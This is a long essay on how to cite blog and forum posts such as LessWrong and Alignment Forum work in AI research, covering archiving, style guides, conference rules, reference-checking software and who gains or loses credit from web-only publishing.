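Citing a version number is the easiest way to deal with edits. If a site numbers its revisions, the reference can include the number of the one the author used. Readers can then see exactly what changed, which they may not be able to do by comparing two snapshots taken months apart. But the number is useful only while the site keeps its history public, so it can't replace an archived copy.

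Software can check a long bibliography for broken links. In *Archiving URLs*, Branwen describes running a program once a month to find broken links on gwern.net, in order to recover a copy of each page before it disappears from search engines and archives. The program won't catch drift, for the reason given above.

### A reference that can outlast the page

Raymond Arnold's 2018 announcement of the Alignment Forum is a convenient test, because an ordinary reference to it doesn't show which version the author read. Suppose that someone cites it today and saves a copy in the Wayback Machine at noon on 5 December 2026. The address of the copy would end like this:

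`/web/20261205120000/(address of the post)`

The fourteen digits are the year, month, day and time of the copy, in universal time, and the original address follows them. The full reference would be:

> Raymond Arnold, "Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta," *LessWrong*, July 10, 2018, post JiMAMNAb55Qq24nES, (address of the post). Version of December 5, 2026, archived at (address of the copy).

If LessWrong changes its domain and the redirect fails, readers can search for the title or the identifier, or open the archived copy. If Arnold rewrites the post, the archived copy still has the cited text. If the Internet Archive closes, readers can look up the original address in another archive. The reference fails only if LessWrong, its mirrors and every archive with a copy all disappear. In BibTeX, the archived address can go in the "note" field.

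The December 2026 copy can't show what the post looked like in July 2018. An author making a claim about the wording in July 2018 should look for a snapshot from that month and cite it instead. If the oldest available snapshot is from several years later, the reference can still give the snapshot's date, but the author shouldn't present its wording as the 2018 wording.

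## What do style guides and reviewers make of blog and forum citations?

The main style guides accept references to blog and forum posts, even posts written under a pseudonym. The big AI conferences don't forbid them either, though their organisers clearly had papers in mind when they wrote the rules. Wikipedia and many systematic reviews are stricter. Since 2025 authors have also had to consider software that checks for invented references, which can wrongly flag a real but obscure web page.

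### One post in three styles

"Simulators" is a well-known Alignment Forum post, published on 2 September 2022 under the name "janus". It argues that a language model is better understood as a simulator of many characters than as a single agent with its own goals.

APA style, from the American Psychological Association, is common in the social sciences. It has a pattern for forum posts, which the University of Nevada, Reno sets out in a library guide. For this post it gives:

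> janus. (2022, September 2). *Simulators* [Online forum post]. AI Alignment Forum. (address of the post)

APA formats blog posts differently. Western University's *How do I cite a blog post?* explains that APA counts them as periodicals, so the blog's name takes the place of a journal's. BibTeX entries that describe a blog post as a journal article are therefore more reasonable than they look. Someone who considers the Alignment Forum a blog would drop the bracketed label and italicize the site's name instead of the title. Either format is defensible, but the label tells readers what kind of source is being cited.

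APA doesn't expect writers to find the real name of someone who posts under a username. An example from Australian Catholic University credits a Reddit post only to "u/SoLongAndTired". For comments under a blog post, Royal Roads University quotes the APA manual's instruction to use whatever name appears with the comment. If the real name is also known, Federation University advises giving it, and the forum format has room for both. Raymond Arnold would be cited as "Arnold, R. [Raemon]", which helps a reader who knows only one of the names. Giving both seems fair only when the author has made the connection public.

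The Chicago style is more common in history and the humanities. Its blog pattern gives:

> janus, "Simulators," *AI Alignment Forum*, September 2, 2022, (address of the post).

Chicago also lets writers add "pseud." in brackets after a pseudonym, although a lower-case username hardly needs it.

Many computing papers number their references and follow the style of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Its pattern for a web page gives:

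> janus. "Simulators." AI Alignment Forum. Accessed: Dec. 5, 2026. [Online]. Available: (address of the post)

The only date in this reference is the access date, so a reader could mistake a four-year-old post for a new one. Adding the publication date after the site name would help.

The three styles disagree about access dates. IEEE always requires one, while Chicago requires one only if the page is undated. APA calls for one if the content is designed to change and the page isn't archived, and LaGuardia Community College's *APA* gives a Twitter profile as an example. A forum post has a fixed date, so by the letter of APA and Chicago it needs no access date, even though its author can still edit it. An archived copy is more useful than an access date.

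For a company report, all three styles credit the people named on it, or the organisation if it names nobody. APA lists the most specific group as the author and its parent organisation as the publisher. A report by the "Anthropic Safeguards Research Team" would have the team as author and Anthropic as publisher. If Anthropic alone were the author, APA would leave out the publisher to avoid repeating the name. IEEE's pattern for technical reports also includes the company's city and a report number. Most AI companies' web reports have no number, so the web page pattern usually fits them better.

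Even strict journals sometimes accept citations of blog and forum posts. "Role play with large language models", a 2023 article in *Nature* by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, cites the post "Simulators" and lists its author as Janus.

### Giving credit and comparing results

Conference rules require authors to credit earlier work they used or built on, and to compare their results with other people's. Giving credit takes one sentence and a line in the bibliography, while a comparison may involve running the other method on the same tests for weeks. Conferences therefore excuse authors from comparing their results with very recent work, but they are much less willing to excuse them from giving credit.

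The 2026 NeurIPS handbook treats papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous, and reviewers may not reject a submission because it compares badly with them. But a paper that influenced the submission counts as prior work whatever its date, and the authors must cite and discuss it.

Suppose a forum post on 20 March described a new way to train sparse autoencoders, and NeurIPS applied its rule to posts as well as papers. If a team had reached the same method independently, NeurIPS would expect it to mention the post if possible, but couldn't reject its paper for lacking a comparison. The team would have to credit the post if it got the method there.

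| Conference | What authors have to cite | Recent work that they need not compare with |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Any paper that influenced the submission | Papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 |
| ICML 2026 | Publications that significantly influenced the work | Work made public less than two months before the deadline |
| ICLR 2026 | Unrefereed work is encouraged, not required | Papers published in the last two months, and arXiv-only papers of any age |
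| ACL conferences | Relevant refereed work, and anything that influenced the authors | Papers less than three months old |

None of these rules mentions blogs or forums. The policy of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language technology, comes closest. ACL expects authors to cite relevant work "regardless of when and how that work was presented to the community". Its separate rule about anonymity defines a preprint as any unrefereed paper posted online, on a preprint server or elsewhere. That definition covers a research post written like a paper but not a ten-line comment.

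The other three leave more to interpretation. NeurIPS treats arXiv papers like published ones but doesn't explain whether a forum post is a "paper". ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to cite influential "publications" without defining the word. It is also the most lenient about recent work, since authors don't have to discuss it, let alone run experiments.

ICLR's 2026 guide tells reviewers that arXiv is not a peer-reviewed venue, so authors may be excused for not knowing about papers that appear only there. ICLR strongly encourages authors to cite such papers if they know of them, but reviewers can't reject a submission for failing to compare its work with those papers. A forum post presumably gets no more weight than an arXiv paper.

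ACL is also the only one of the four that explicitly prefers the refereed version. Once a preprint has become a refereed publication, authors should cite the publication in addition to the preprint or instead of it. For Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum's work on grokking, they should cite the later ICLR paper, and also the original post if they rely on something that appears only there. *Towards Monosemanticity* and other papers that exist only on the Transformer Circuits thread have no refereed version to cite.

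These rules protect an author who has never seen a relevant post, but not one who used it without citing it. ACL tells authors to cite sound, relevant research they know of "even if it has not been peer-reviewed", and certainly if it influenced them. Dates can still cause arguments. If an author posts an idea in January, rewrites the post in March and puts a paper on arXiv in May, NeurIPS leaves the area chair (a senior reviewer who oversees a group of submissions) to decide which date counts.

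### What might a reviewer object to?

ICLR's guide includes two sample reviews from past conferences as models for new reviewers. In the one that recommends rejection, the reviewer complains that the submission relies on a workshop paper to show that its problem exists. ICLR had rejected the conference version of that workshop paper after reviewers found serious faults, so the reviewer concludes, "that is not work to build upon".

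The reviewer objected that the paper used a workshop source to support a central premise, and that the source's flaws were publicly documented. A forum post is open to the same objection if a paper's main argument depends on it, although the post's comment thread may be the only record of criticism. Citing a post as the origin of an idea is much safer because the citation then supports only a claim about who proposed the idea.

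Reviewers can also ask for a forum citation. ACL tells them to point out relevant public research that a submission has missed, whether or not it is refereed, but normally not to penalise the authors if the missing work is only a preprint. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for ACL's conferences, counts a missing reference as a weakness only if the work was published at least three months before the deadline, and posting a paper on arXiv doesn't count as publishing it. Reviewers should list any other missing references as suggestions. A reviewer who wants a paper rejected because it ignored a LessWrong post is therefore going against the guidelines, unless there is reason to think the authors took something from the post.

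The sample review illustrates an objection to a weak source but doesn't show how often reviewers make one. ICLR would be the best place to count, because it publishes the reviews of every submission on OpenReview, the website it uses for reviewing. NeurIPS publishes reviews of accepted papers, but publishes those of rejected papers only if the authors agree, so a count there would miss many cases in which a poor source contributed to a rejection.

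### Citing one's own post in a blind submission

All four conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which is awkward when a paper grew out of its authors' own forum post. Leaving the post out may look like a failure to credit earlier work, but writing "as we argued on the Alignment Forum" reveals who wrote the paper.

If the post is a separate piece of work, authors can cite it as though somebody else had written it. ICLR gives 2027 authors this advice about their own arXiv papers, and ICML and NeurIPS have similar rules. NeurIPS suggests "In the previous work of Smith et al." instead of "In our previous work". ICLR will reject a paper without review if the text reveals who wrote it, and one careless "our" can reveal that.

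If the post is an earlier version of the submitted paper, the authors should generally not mention it until the conference has made its decision. ICLR allows papers already posted on websites without peer review, and a nearly identical public version doesn't break anonymity as long as the submission doesn't refer to it. NeurIPS also allows work that is already public as a preprint, and authors don't have to cite the preprint.

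ACL asks reviewers to report any text that overlaps heavily with a submission, because they can't tell whether the authors are reusing their own words or stealing someone else's. The area chair or the organisers can see the authors' names and can normally settle the matter. This is harder if a post was published under a username, so the authors should be ready to show that the account is theirs.

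The third-person method also works less well in a small field, where only a few people may be working on a given alignment problem. A reviewer who follows the link to a cited post may find a promise to turn it into a paper, and perhaps a comment thread in which the author discusses the next experiment. NeurIPS doesn't reject papers because a named version exists online, but it may treat aggressive advertising of a paper under review as a violation. It is therefore unwise to announce the submission on a forum that many likely reviewers read.

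Authors sometimes want to send reviewers to a post for details that won't fit in the paper. ACL Rolling Review forbids sending reviewers to documents they can't see, which rules out a draft that only invited readers can open but not a public post. NeurIPS makes authors responsible for ensuring that reviewers can open any linked material anonymously. Putting the details in an appendix is simpler.

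### Wikipedia and evidence reviews

Wikipedia's policy classes blogs, personal websites and forum posts as self-published, and editors generally can't use them as sources. The policy makes an exception for established experts whose work on the subject has already appeared in reliable, independent publications. Paul Christiano has published on AI alignment at major conferences, so an editor could argue for citing his post "What failure looks like". A pseudonymous author would find it harder to qualify, because editors need a publication record to check. Even an expert's post can't support claims about another living person.

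Wikipedia editors can use a self-published source, such as a company website, for uncontroversial facts about whoever published it. Anthropic's website can therefore support a statement that the company released a certain paper, but it is much weaker support for a statement that the paper's conclusions are right. An arXiv copy doesn't help, because Wikipedia regards preprints as self-published too. A conference version would help, as would a newspaper article or an independent researcher's paper that discusses the post.

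Some systematic reviews, such as *AI Safety for Everyone*, exclude web-only work by rule. Others miss it because they search only databases that don't list forum posts. Readers should find it easier to allow for an explicit rule, since it has to be stated in the review. A database search looks neutral, so readers may conclude that nobody has studied a question when all the discussion of it is on LessWrong.

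Reviewers of evidence can avoid this by searching for grey literature, meaning material that appears outside journals and commercial publishing. In 2019, Vahid Garousi, Michael Felderer and Mika Mäntylä published guidelines for software engineering reviews that cover practitioners' writing as well as academic papers. They sort grey literature into three tiers by the control and expertise behind it, with blogs in the lowest. That ranking is reasonable for a typical blog, but it would put a 25-author paper on the Transformer Circuits thread in the same tier as an unknown writer's opinion piece. Reviewers of AI safety research would have to judge posts individually.

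### The rise in invented references

Language models sometimes produce references to works that don't exist, and authors who don't check them include them in their papers. The most widely quoted figures come from an audit by Maxim Topaz and four colleagues, which *The Lancet* published as a letter on 7 May 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one biomedical paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

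The audit covered nearly 2.5 million papers with 125.6 million references. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, Topaz's team checked only the 97.1 million references with an identifier from PubMed, the main biomedical index, and found 4,046 fabrications. PubMed doesn't index blog and forum posts, so these would have been among the 23% of references the team left out. The team therefore can't have mistaken a genuine post for a fake. It will also have missed any invented reference without a PubMed identifier, so the true fabrication rate is probably higher.

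Some of the 4,046 may be genuine works. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the system's precision as 91%, so about nine in every hundred references it called fabricated were not. Practical Neurology adds that the team didn't estimate how many fabrications the system missed and couldn't establish what caused them. Possible causes include careless use of AI and companies that sell fake papers.

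In a larger study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from arXiv, two other preprint servers and a biomedical archive to existing works. Some references failed to match even before language models became common, so they measured how far the failure rate had risen since then. By August 2025 the excess on arXiv was 0.39% of references, or about 3,350 that month. They estimated 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025.

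ACL Rolling Review now lists fabricated citations among the reasons for rejecting a paper without review, and arXiv can now ban the authors for a year.

### Do the checkers flag genuine web pages?

They can, especially if they rely on academic databases. Zhao and colleagues looked at references that had failed to match and found two main causes of false alarms, titles the software had misread and sources that weren't academic. They used a language model to remove references that didn't look academic, then looked up the remaining failures in Google Scholar.

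In that last step they accepted a reference if Scholar had a matching record, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title. A genuine forum post could therefore pass even if Scholar listed it only as a citation. An invented title that several authors had copied from one another would also pass.

Other checkers avoid most web pages by design. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from ACL's conferences and workshops, but checked only references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue. Their software flagged 2,950 papers in which at least one cited title had no close match in the databases. They then checked by hand and confirmed invented references in 295, so nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms, even though the references pointed to well-indexed sources. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) shows a similar gap in computing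 education research, where manual checks confirmed that 30 of 464 candidates were invented.

Sakai and colleagues suggest treating a paper as doubtful if it has three or four flagged references, reasoning that a matching error rarely happens several times in the same paper. This made sense in their sample, where only 5% of papers with one flag had an invented reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more. But the error would recur in a paper that cites several web-only sources, because they are all missing from the databases for the same reason. A checker that doesn't exclude web pages could flag all six forum posts in an honest alignment paper's bibliography.

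ICLR's check for its 2026 conference was better suited to such papers because it used an ordinary web search as well as databases. ICLR (2026) says the check still had a "significant false positive rate", but its example is a paper whose title the authors had translated into English, not a blog or forum post. At least three people looked at each flagged paper before the conference rejected it, and the authors could appeal. A citation to a forum post that is still online should pass this review, since anyone can open the post.

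None of these studies reports how often checkers wrongly flag web-only sources in particular. The risk is probably greatest for a post that is no longer online, because a dead link to an unindexed work by a pseudonymous author looks like a fabricated citation. With an archived copy, a checker can confirm in a few seconds that the post existed.

Errors in a reference can also make a real post look invented. Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as invented if they found a similar paper but at least two important details, such as the authors, venue or page numbers, were wrong. By that test, a reference to a real post could count as a fabrication if it listed "Alignment Forum" as the author and a made-up journal as the venue. The common reference to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* with a nonexistent volume and page number already meets part of that test. Authors are safer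 describing the source as an "online forum post" or "web page" and giving its exact title and a working link.

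## Who gains and who loses credit?

A complete and accurate reference shows readers whose work a paper has used, but by itself it does little for the cited author's career. For that, researchers have to find the work and cite it, an index has to count the citations, and somebody who decides on jobs, grants or visas has to care about the count. Web-only work can lose credit at any of these steps, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

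Lost credit is easiest to demonstrate where citations are counted. OpenAlex drops references to documents it has no record of, and Google Scholar can split one post's citations among several entries. A typical forum post probably loses some citations this way, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

Citation counts also seem to matter in hiring. Most of the faculty Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed consider citations when they judge candidates, though the survey covered only ten elite universities. AI companies and small safety organisations may rely more on people who already know a candidate's work.

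The evidence on grants is thinner. In 2020 two volunteers released the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, a list of research on the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution). One of their main aims was to help donors assess organisations, and they collected citation counts for nearly every item that could have one. They also warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. The volunteers evidently expected donors to look at citation counts, but this doesn't show how many did.

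The main evidence on visas is the rules themselves. Applicants for a US "extraordinary ability" visa can submit scholarly articles as evidence. They can also submit evidence of original contributions of major significance, which they often support with citation counts. A much-cited forum post could help show such a contribution, but the applicant might struggle to persuade an immigration officer that it is a scholarly article. It is unclear how often this decides a case.

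Recognition in one place can help a post gain recognition elsewhere. A participant in Slattery's discussion of Google Scholar thought that listing EA Forum posts there might affect whether Wikipedia accepts some of them as reliable sources.

Whether researchers find and cite web-only work in the first place is mostly a matter of testimony. The fullest account comes from mechanistic interpretability.

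### Two communities that overlooked each other

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, argue that two groups of researchers spent years studying the inside of language models while paying little attention to each other. The older group came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. It was publishing detailed analyses of neural networks by 2016 and started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. The workshop immediately became one of the most popular at the ACL conferences, and in 2020 ACL gave the subject its own track.

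The newer group came from computer vision. Interpretability there mostly meant highlighting the pixels that influenced a network's answer, and Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his study of circuits from that approach. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the circuits work was new and important in vision. But when Olah's team turned to language models in 2021, it entered a field where others already had similar goals and methods.

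Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often took up the subject because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on blogs, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. They rarely used arXiv or academic venues, and some people in the alignment community argued against publishing at all because it might speed up the development of dangerous AI capabilities.

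As a result, many NLP researchers didn't know that the other community was growing. The newcomers may have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

The newcomers eventually began publishing at conferences, and NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper failed "to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years or so. Others called some results "not new" or joked about the time of year when people reinvent probing, an established way of testing what information a network's internal activity contains.

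Saphra and Wiegreffe use activation patching as an example of misplaced credit. The technique involves copying some of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see how the output changes. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda attributed it to a paper from that year, though two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Newcomers who relied on the guide probably repeated the attribution. Many of the field's tutorials also began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, which left out most of the older group's work.

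Each group therefore failed to credit the other's work, but the format of publication can explain only why NLP researchers missed forum posts, which are easy to miss when searching academic databases. The newcomers overlooked NLP papers that were free to read, had permanent identifiers and appeared in the indexes. The paper that Belinkov criticised was itself on arXiv. Moving the forum posts there might have helped NLP researchers notice them, but it wouldn't have made forum writers read ACL papers.

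Saphra and Wiegreffe rely heavily on social media posts, which show that people complained about missing references but not how many were missing. They are also closer to the older research community, since both had published on interpreting language models by 2019. In their cultural sense of the word, a paper is "mechanistic" if its lead authors entered the field through the newer community, whatever its method.

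A later review supports part of their account. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found only 23 publications from 2024. They say such searches miss work because many researchers don't use the term and because much of the research appeared on blogs and forums, which the databases don't list. The count doesn't show how much each cause contributed, and posting the work on arXiv instead would not have raised it much, because Web of Science mainly covers journals and conference proceedings.

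The newcomers' defenders have two replies. One, reported by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, is that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. The other, which Saphra and Wiegreffe emphasise, is that the newcomers brought attention and money. Charities linked to effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and students wanted to work on it. Many of the earlier researchers started to use the label too, partly to show that they were part of the same conversation.

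This is a good reply to the complaint that the newcomers harmed the field, but not to the complaint about credit. A larger field helps older researchers who can attract its students and grants, but not those whose papers everybody has forgotten. It can even hurt them if thousands of new readers learn the history from the same incomplete tutorial.

Academic rules also kept the groups apart. ACL used to restrict when authors could post preprints of papers under review, which discouraged the newcomers from submitting to its conferences. ACL has since dropped that policy, but in 2024 the newcomers still preferred general machine learning conferences.

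Researchers can form separate communities even when they publish in the same places. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them. Publishing on forums can't explain this division, since these were all conference papers. The study measured coauthorship, not citations, and it left out preprints.

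### How the logit lens became a standard reference

Work published only on the web can still gain recognition. The 2020 LessWrong post *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist, introduced the "logit lens", which became a common tool for studying language models.

A model such as GPT-2 processes text in a series of layers. In the version nostalgebraist mainly describes, each layer produces a list of 1,600 numbers for every position in the text. After the last layer, the model converts each list into scores, called logits, for the 50,257 words and word fragments that could come next. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the lists from earlier layers, as though the model had stopped there.

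The results often look like rough drafts of the final prediction. In one example, the text stops after the "aut" in "autoregressive". The middle layers predict the ending of "autoreceptor", and the later layers predict the correct ending.

Academic papers generally credit the post by username. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite "nostalgebraist, 2020", alongside two later papers by other people. The 2023 paper on the tuned lens, an improved version of the method, also cites the username, and its first figure compares the two methods, labelling them "theirs" and "ours". A paper on how the length of a prompt affects the results describes the technique as "first introduced by nostalgebraist". A teaching page from Bau Lab, a university research group that studies interpretability, links to the post by title but wrongly calls it "an anonymous blog post". The error matters for credit because a pseudonymous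 author, unlike an anonymous one, has a name that others can cite and that can gain a reputation.

Nobody seems to have published a total for these citations. One commenter guessed that academic papers cite the post more than any other LessWrong post and asked for figures, but no reply in the thread gives any. LessWrong lists about 75 links to the post from other posts and comments, the latest from July 2026. Three of them come from versions of one reading list: the original, its copy on the EA Forum and an updated edition.

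Whether the academic citations are counted under somebody's name depends on the index and the author. Google Scholar could collect them under "nostalgebraist", and the person behind the username could claim the entry on a profile. A hiring committee that searched for the author's legal name would still find nothing unless the author had made the connection public. The username has received plenty of credit, but the author can use that credit in a job application only by giving up the pseudonym.

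Other contributors to the post have received less credit. Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the model's input as well as its output. Gurkenglas also pointed out that the post's measure of difference (KL divergence) isn't a true distance, so it couldn't support the picture of the model jumping away from its input and then moving smoothly towards an answer. The author ran the new comparison, found a much smaller jump, and added a long section to the post, thanking them both. In an academic paper, these thanks might have gone in the acknowledgements, which citation indexes don't count either. But someone who contributes this much to a draft paper has some chance of becoming a co-author, while forum commenters are seldom considered for co-authorship.

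Some credit may also belong to an academic paper, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020). A later commenter described its method as essentially the same as nostalgebraist's and a few months older. Kao and colleagues applied the output layer of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, to the activity of earlier layers. In most of the models they tested, this recovered over 80% of the input at nearly every intermediate layer. nostalgebraist applied the same operation to GPT-2 but found almost the reverse, with early layers hardly ever looking like the input.

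It is not clear that the paper described the operation first. In January 2020 it had another title, *Further Boosting BERT-based Models by Duplicating Existing Layers*, and its abstract was about removing and copying layers. The version that presents decoding as the main finding dates from February 2021, after the post. (Anyone who needs to settle the matter can open the first version on arXiv.)

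The paper by Kao and colleagues had named authors, a university affiliation and an arXiv number, but researchers who study GPT-style models still tend to credit the post. The post had advantages unrelated to indexing. It gave its method a memorable name, included a notebook of code that readers could run, and dealt with the kind of model that most people soon wanted to understand.

The logit lens is an example of a pseudonymous, web-only post that became a standard reference. We can't infer from it how often this happens, because it is famous for having succeeded and nobody keeps a list of equally good posts that academics never found.

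### What do the field's statistics count?

People who can't read everything in AI safety often rely on summaries, whose compilers have to decide what to include. These decisions can compound. *AI Safety for Everyone* drew most of its 383 papers from two commercial databases, then used citation counts to choose which papers to present as influential. Work that exists only on a forum was excluded before citations were counted.

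Broader and narrower definitions give very different results. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks technology research, used machine learning in *Still a drop in the bucket* to find articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety. LessWrong's *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* is much narrower, since it excludes academic papers and counts links on the site. The table compares these two with the 2020 database and a 2026 project that used a language model to classify the papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences.

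| Measure | What it counts | Size | What comes out on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI Safety Bibliographic Database | Papers, books and reports from safety organisations, 2016–2020 | About 360 | Work from organisations on its list |
| ETO | Articles related to safety in a very broad sense, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford |
| 2026 classification | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 | 2,328 | Depends on how it assigns papers to organisations |
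| LessWrong's link count | Links to posts from 2022 | 100 posts shown | "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" |

In the 2020 database, counting blog posts reversed a trend. The number of technical safety papers from the listed organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but when the compilers included web posts, their count rose from 125 to 161. They didn't trust the rise much, because a post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper and they had collected posts haphazardly. So they sensibly left web posts out of the main analysis, but a donor who looked only at the charts would have seen a field in decline.

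Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thought the database favoured papers with authors at well-known laboratories. He compared two papers from the same year with the same first author, Dan Hendrycks. The database included "AugMix", which had co-authors from DeepMind. It left out a paper on how networks cope with corrupted images, which had no DeepMind co-authors but had four times as many citations, enough to top the 2019 list by a wide margin. Steinhardt worried that this kind of bias would hurt junior PhD students most.

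The compilers replied that they favoured safety organisations, not large ones, and that small organisations were more likely to answer their emails. They conceded that they had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers and that this was unfair. They added the missing paper and two others that Steinhardt had suggested, but expected to remove all three later as too focused on near-term problems. Steinhardt answered that DeepMind's papers on the same subjects should then be removed too, and one of the compilers agreed that most of them should.

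Format played no part in this dispute, since both Hendrycks papers were conventional publications, but affiliation still seems to have affected which one the compilers noticed. Their charts also divided the credit for each paper only among the organisations they listed, so a paper by four students at unlisted institutions and one DeepMind employee could count entirely towards DeepMind.

The 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted over the period, so it doesn't depend on affiliation to find papers. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Most of the growth came from outside the field's established organisations and funders. They had a verified connection to five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but to only 150 of the 954 whose text the team could check in 2026.

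But the team acknowledges that conference papers leave out a large part of safety work, including preprints, reports and blog posts. The gap is bigger for some topics than for others. The classification included 657 papers on interpretability but only nine on AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm), eight on strategy and forecasting, and two on the welfare of AI systems. A department that judged candidates by papers at these conferences would favour people who study interpretability over people who study control, regardless of the quality of their work.

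The ranking of organisations depends on the rule for assigning papers. If each paper counts only for the organisation that led it, MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, comes first with 48 papers. If a paper counts for any organisation with at least one affiliated author, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Anthropic's total excludes anything that appeared only on the Transformer Circuits thread.

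LessWrong's link count from December 2023 includes work that the other measures miss. Nanda's post on grokking had 48 links, and nine posts from Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI were among the 100 most-linked posts from 2022. arXiv rejected both Nanda's post and Byrnes's series.

However, the count is also distorted, because it ranks posts by the total score of the posts and comments that link to them, so a link from a popular post counts for more. MIRI's announcement of its "Death With Dignity" strategy came second with 73 links, while "Simulators" came fourth with 127 because the pages linking to it had lower scores on average.

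Authors can also link to their own posts. In the comments on *2022 and all time posts by pingback count*, one author joked that all their posts would probably vanish from the list without self-citations. A developer offered to add a column that excluded them, but thought a popular follow-up was still a good sign about the original post. Including self-citations is reasonable for finding posts worth rereading, which is why LessWrong compiled the list, but the counts would be a poor basis for comparing researchers because anyone who splits an argument into fifteen linked posts raises their own total.

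Links within the site also measure something different from academic influence. In *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles*, a reader asked for the most cited posts, and another had to ask which kind of citation the first reader meant. LessWrong has no live ranking for either kind, so the 2023 count was still the best available answer.

### Does web-only publishing cost unknown authors the most?

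The credit an author loses by publishing only on a web page is the difference between the citations the work gets there and those it would get with an arXiv copy as well. This loss may be larger for unknown authors, who need search engines and databases to bring in readers, than for famous laboratories, whose websites readers seek out. But an unknown author would probably get fewer citations on arXiv too, so a low citation count alone doesn't show how much was lost by leaving the work off arXiv.

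Some invented numbers show how much the answer depends on the meaning of "most":

| Author | Citations with web page only | Citations with an arXiv copy too | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous laboratory | 400 | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| Unknown researcher | 10 | 20 | 10 (50%) |

Suppose missing citations leave a laboratory with 400 citations instead of 500, and an unknown researcher with 10 instead of 20. The laboratory loses ten times as many citations, but the researcher loses a larger share. The loss might also matter more to the researcher, because a committee learns more from the difference between 10 and 20 citations than from the difference between 400 and 500.

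Nobody has measured figures for this table. To get them, someone would have to compare posts with and without an arXiv copy, by both famous and unknown authors, matched for topic and quality. Topic is fairly easy to match, but quality is much harder because authors tend to put their best posts on arXiv, and a post's LessWrong score partly reflects how well readers already know the author. In the closest existing study, Elazar and colleagues found that posting early on arXiv helped well-known authors no more than others, but they measured conference acceptance, not citations.

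The comparison also applies only if the unknown researcher could have produced an arXiv version. A researcher without an endorser or a hundred spare hours might realistically have published nothing if not for the forum. In that case, the forum gave them readers and comments, even if no index counts them.

How much lost credit matters also depends on whom a researcher needs to impress. Anthropic can do without the citations, and its managers know who did the research. Its junior staff could suffer if they later apply to a university where nobody knows what a web page's eleventh author contributed. A tenured professor can post on a forum without worrying about promotion, but the professor's students still need publications to get their first jobs.

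How much missing citations affect independent researchers depends on who evaluates their work. Funders and training programmes within AI safety often know the forums, so they can judge a post by reading it. One post that links to the logit lens is called "My SERI MATS Application", after an earlier name for the MATS programme, which suggests that some newcomers treat the forum as part of their portfolio. Missing citations may matter little to someone who stays in that community, but they matter far more if the researcher later wants a university job or a visa, because the people who make those decisions don't read the forums and need evidence that an outsider can check.

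Pseudonymous authors seem to lose the most credit, since even a correctly counted citation goes to a name that isn't on their CV. But they chose to use a pseudonym, sometimes because they value privacy more than credit, and they can recover much of the lost credit by proving that the account is theirs. Independent researchers who post under their own names can't recover lost credit this way.

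## Should this research be published formally instead?

Putting a copy on arXiv gives a post a stable text and gets it indexed without peer review. The case for submitting to a journal or conference therefore rests mostly on who will read and criticise the work. Two posts from 2023 make that case to people who publish on the forums. One recommends conference papers, while the other treats a preprint as often good enough.

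### The case for formal publication

In *Publish or Perish*, Krueger (2023), an academic, recounts urging AI safety researchers outside universities and the big AI companies to submit their work to machine learning conferences. They answered that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. He replied that they couldn't know who else might have useful expertise, and that machine learning researchers were taking safety more seriously as AI improved. They agreed but said they didn't know how to write such papers and had no time to learn. Krueger concluded that funders should require grantees to produce work that outsiders can follow.

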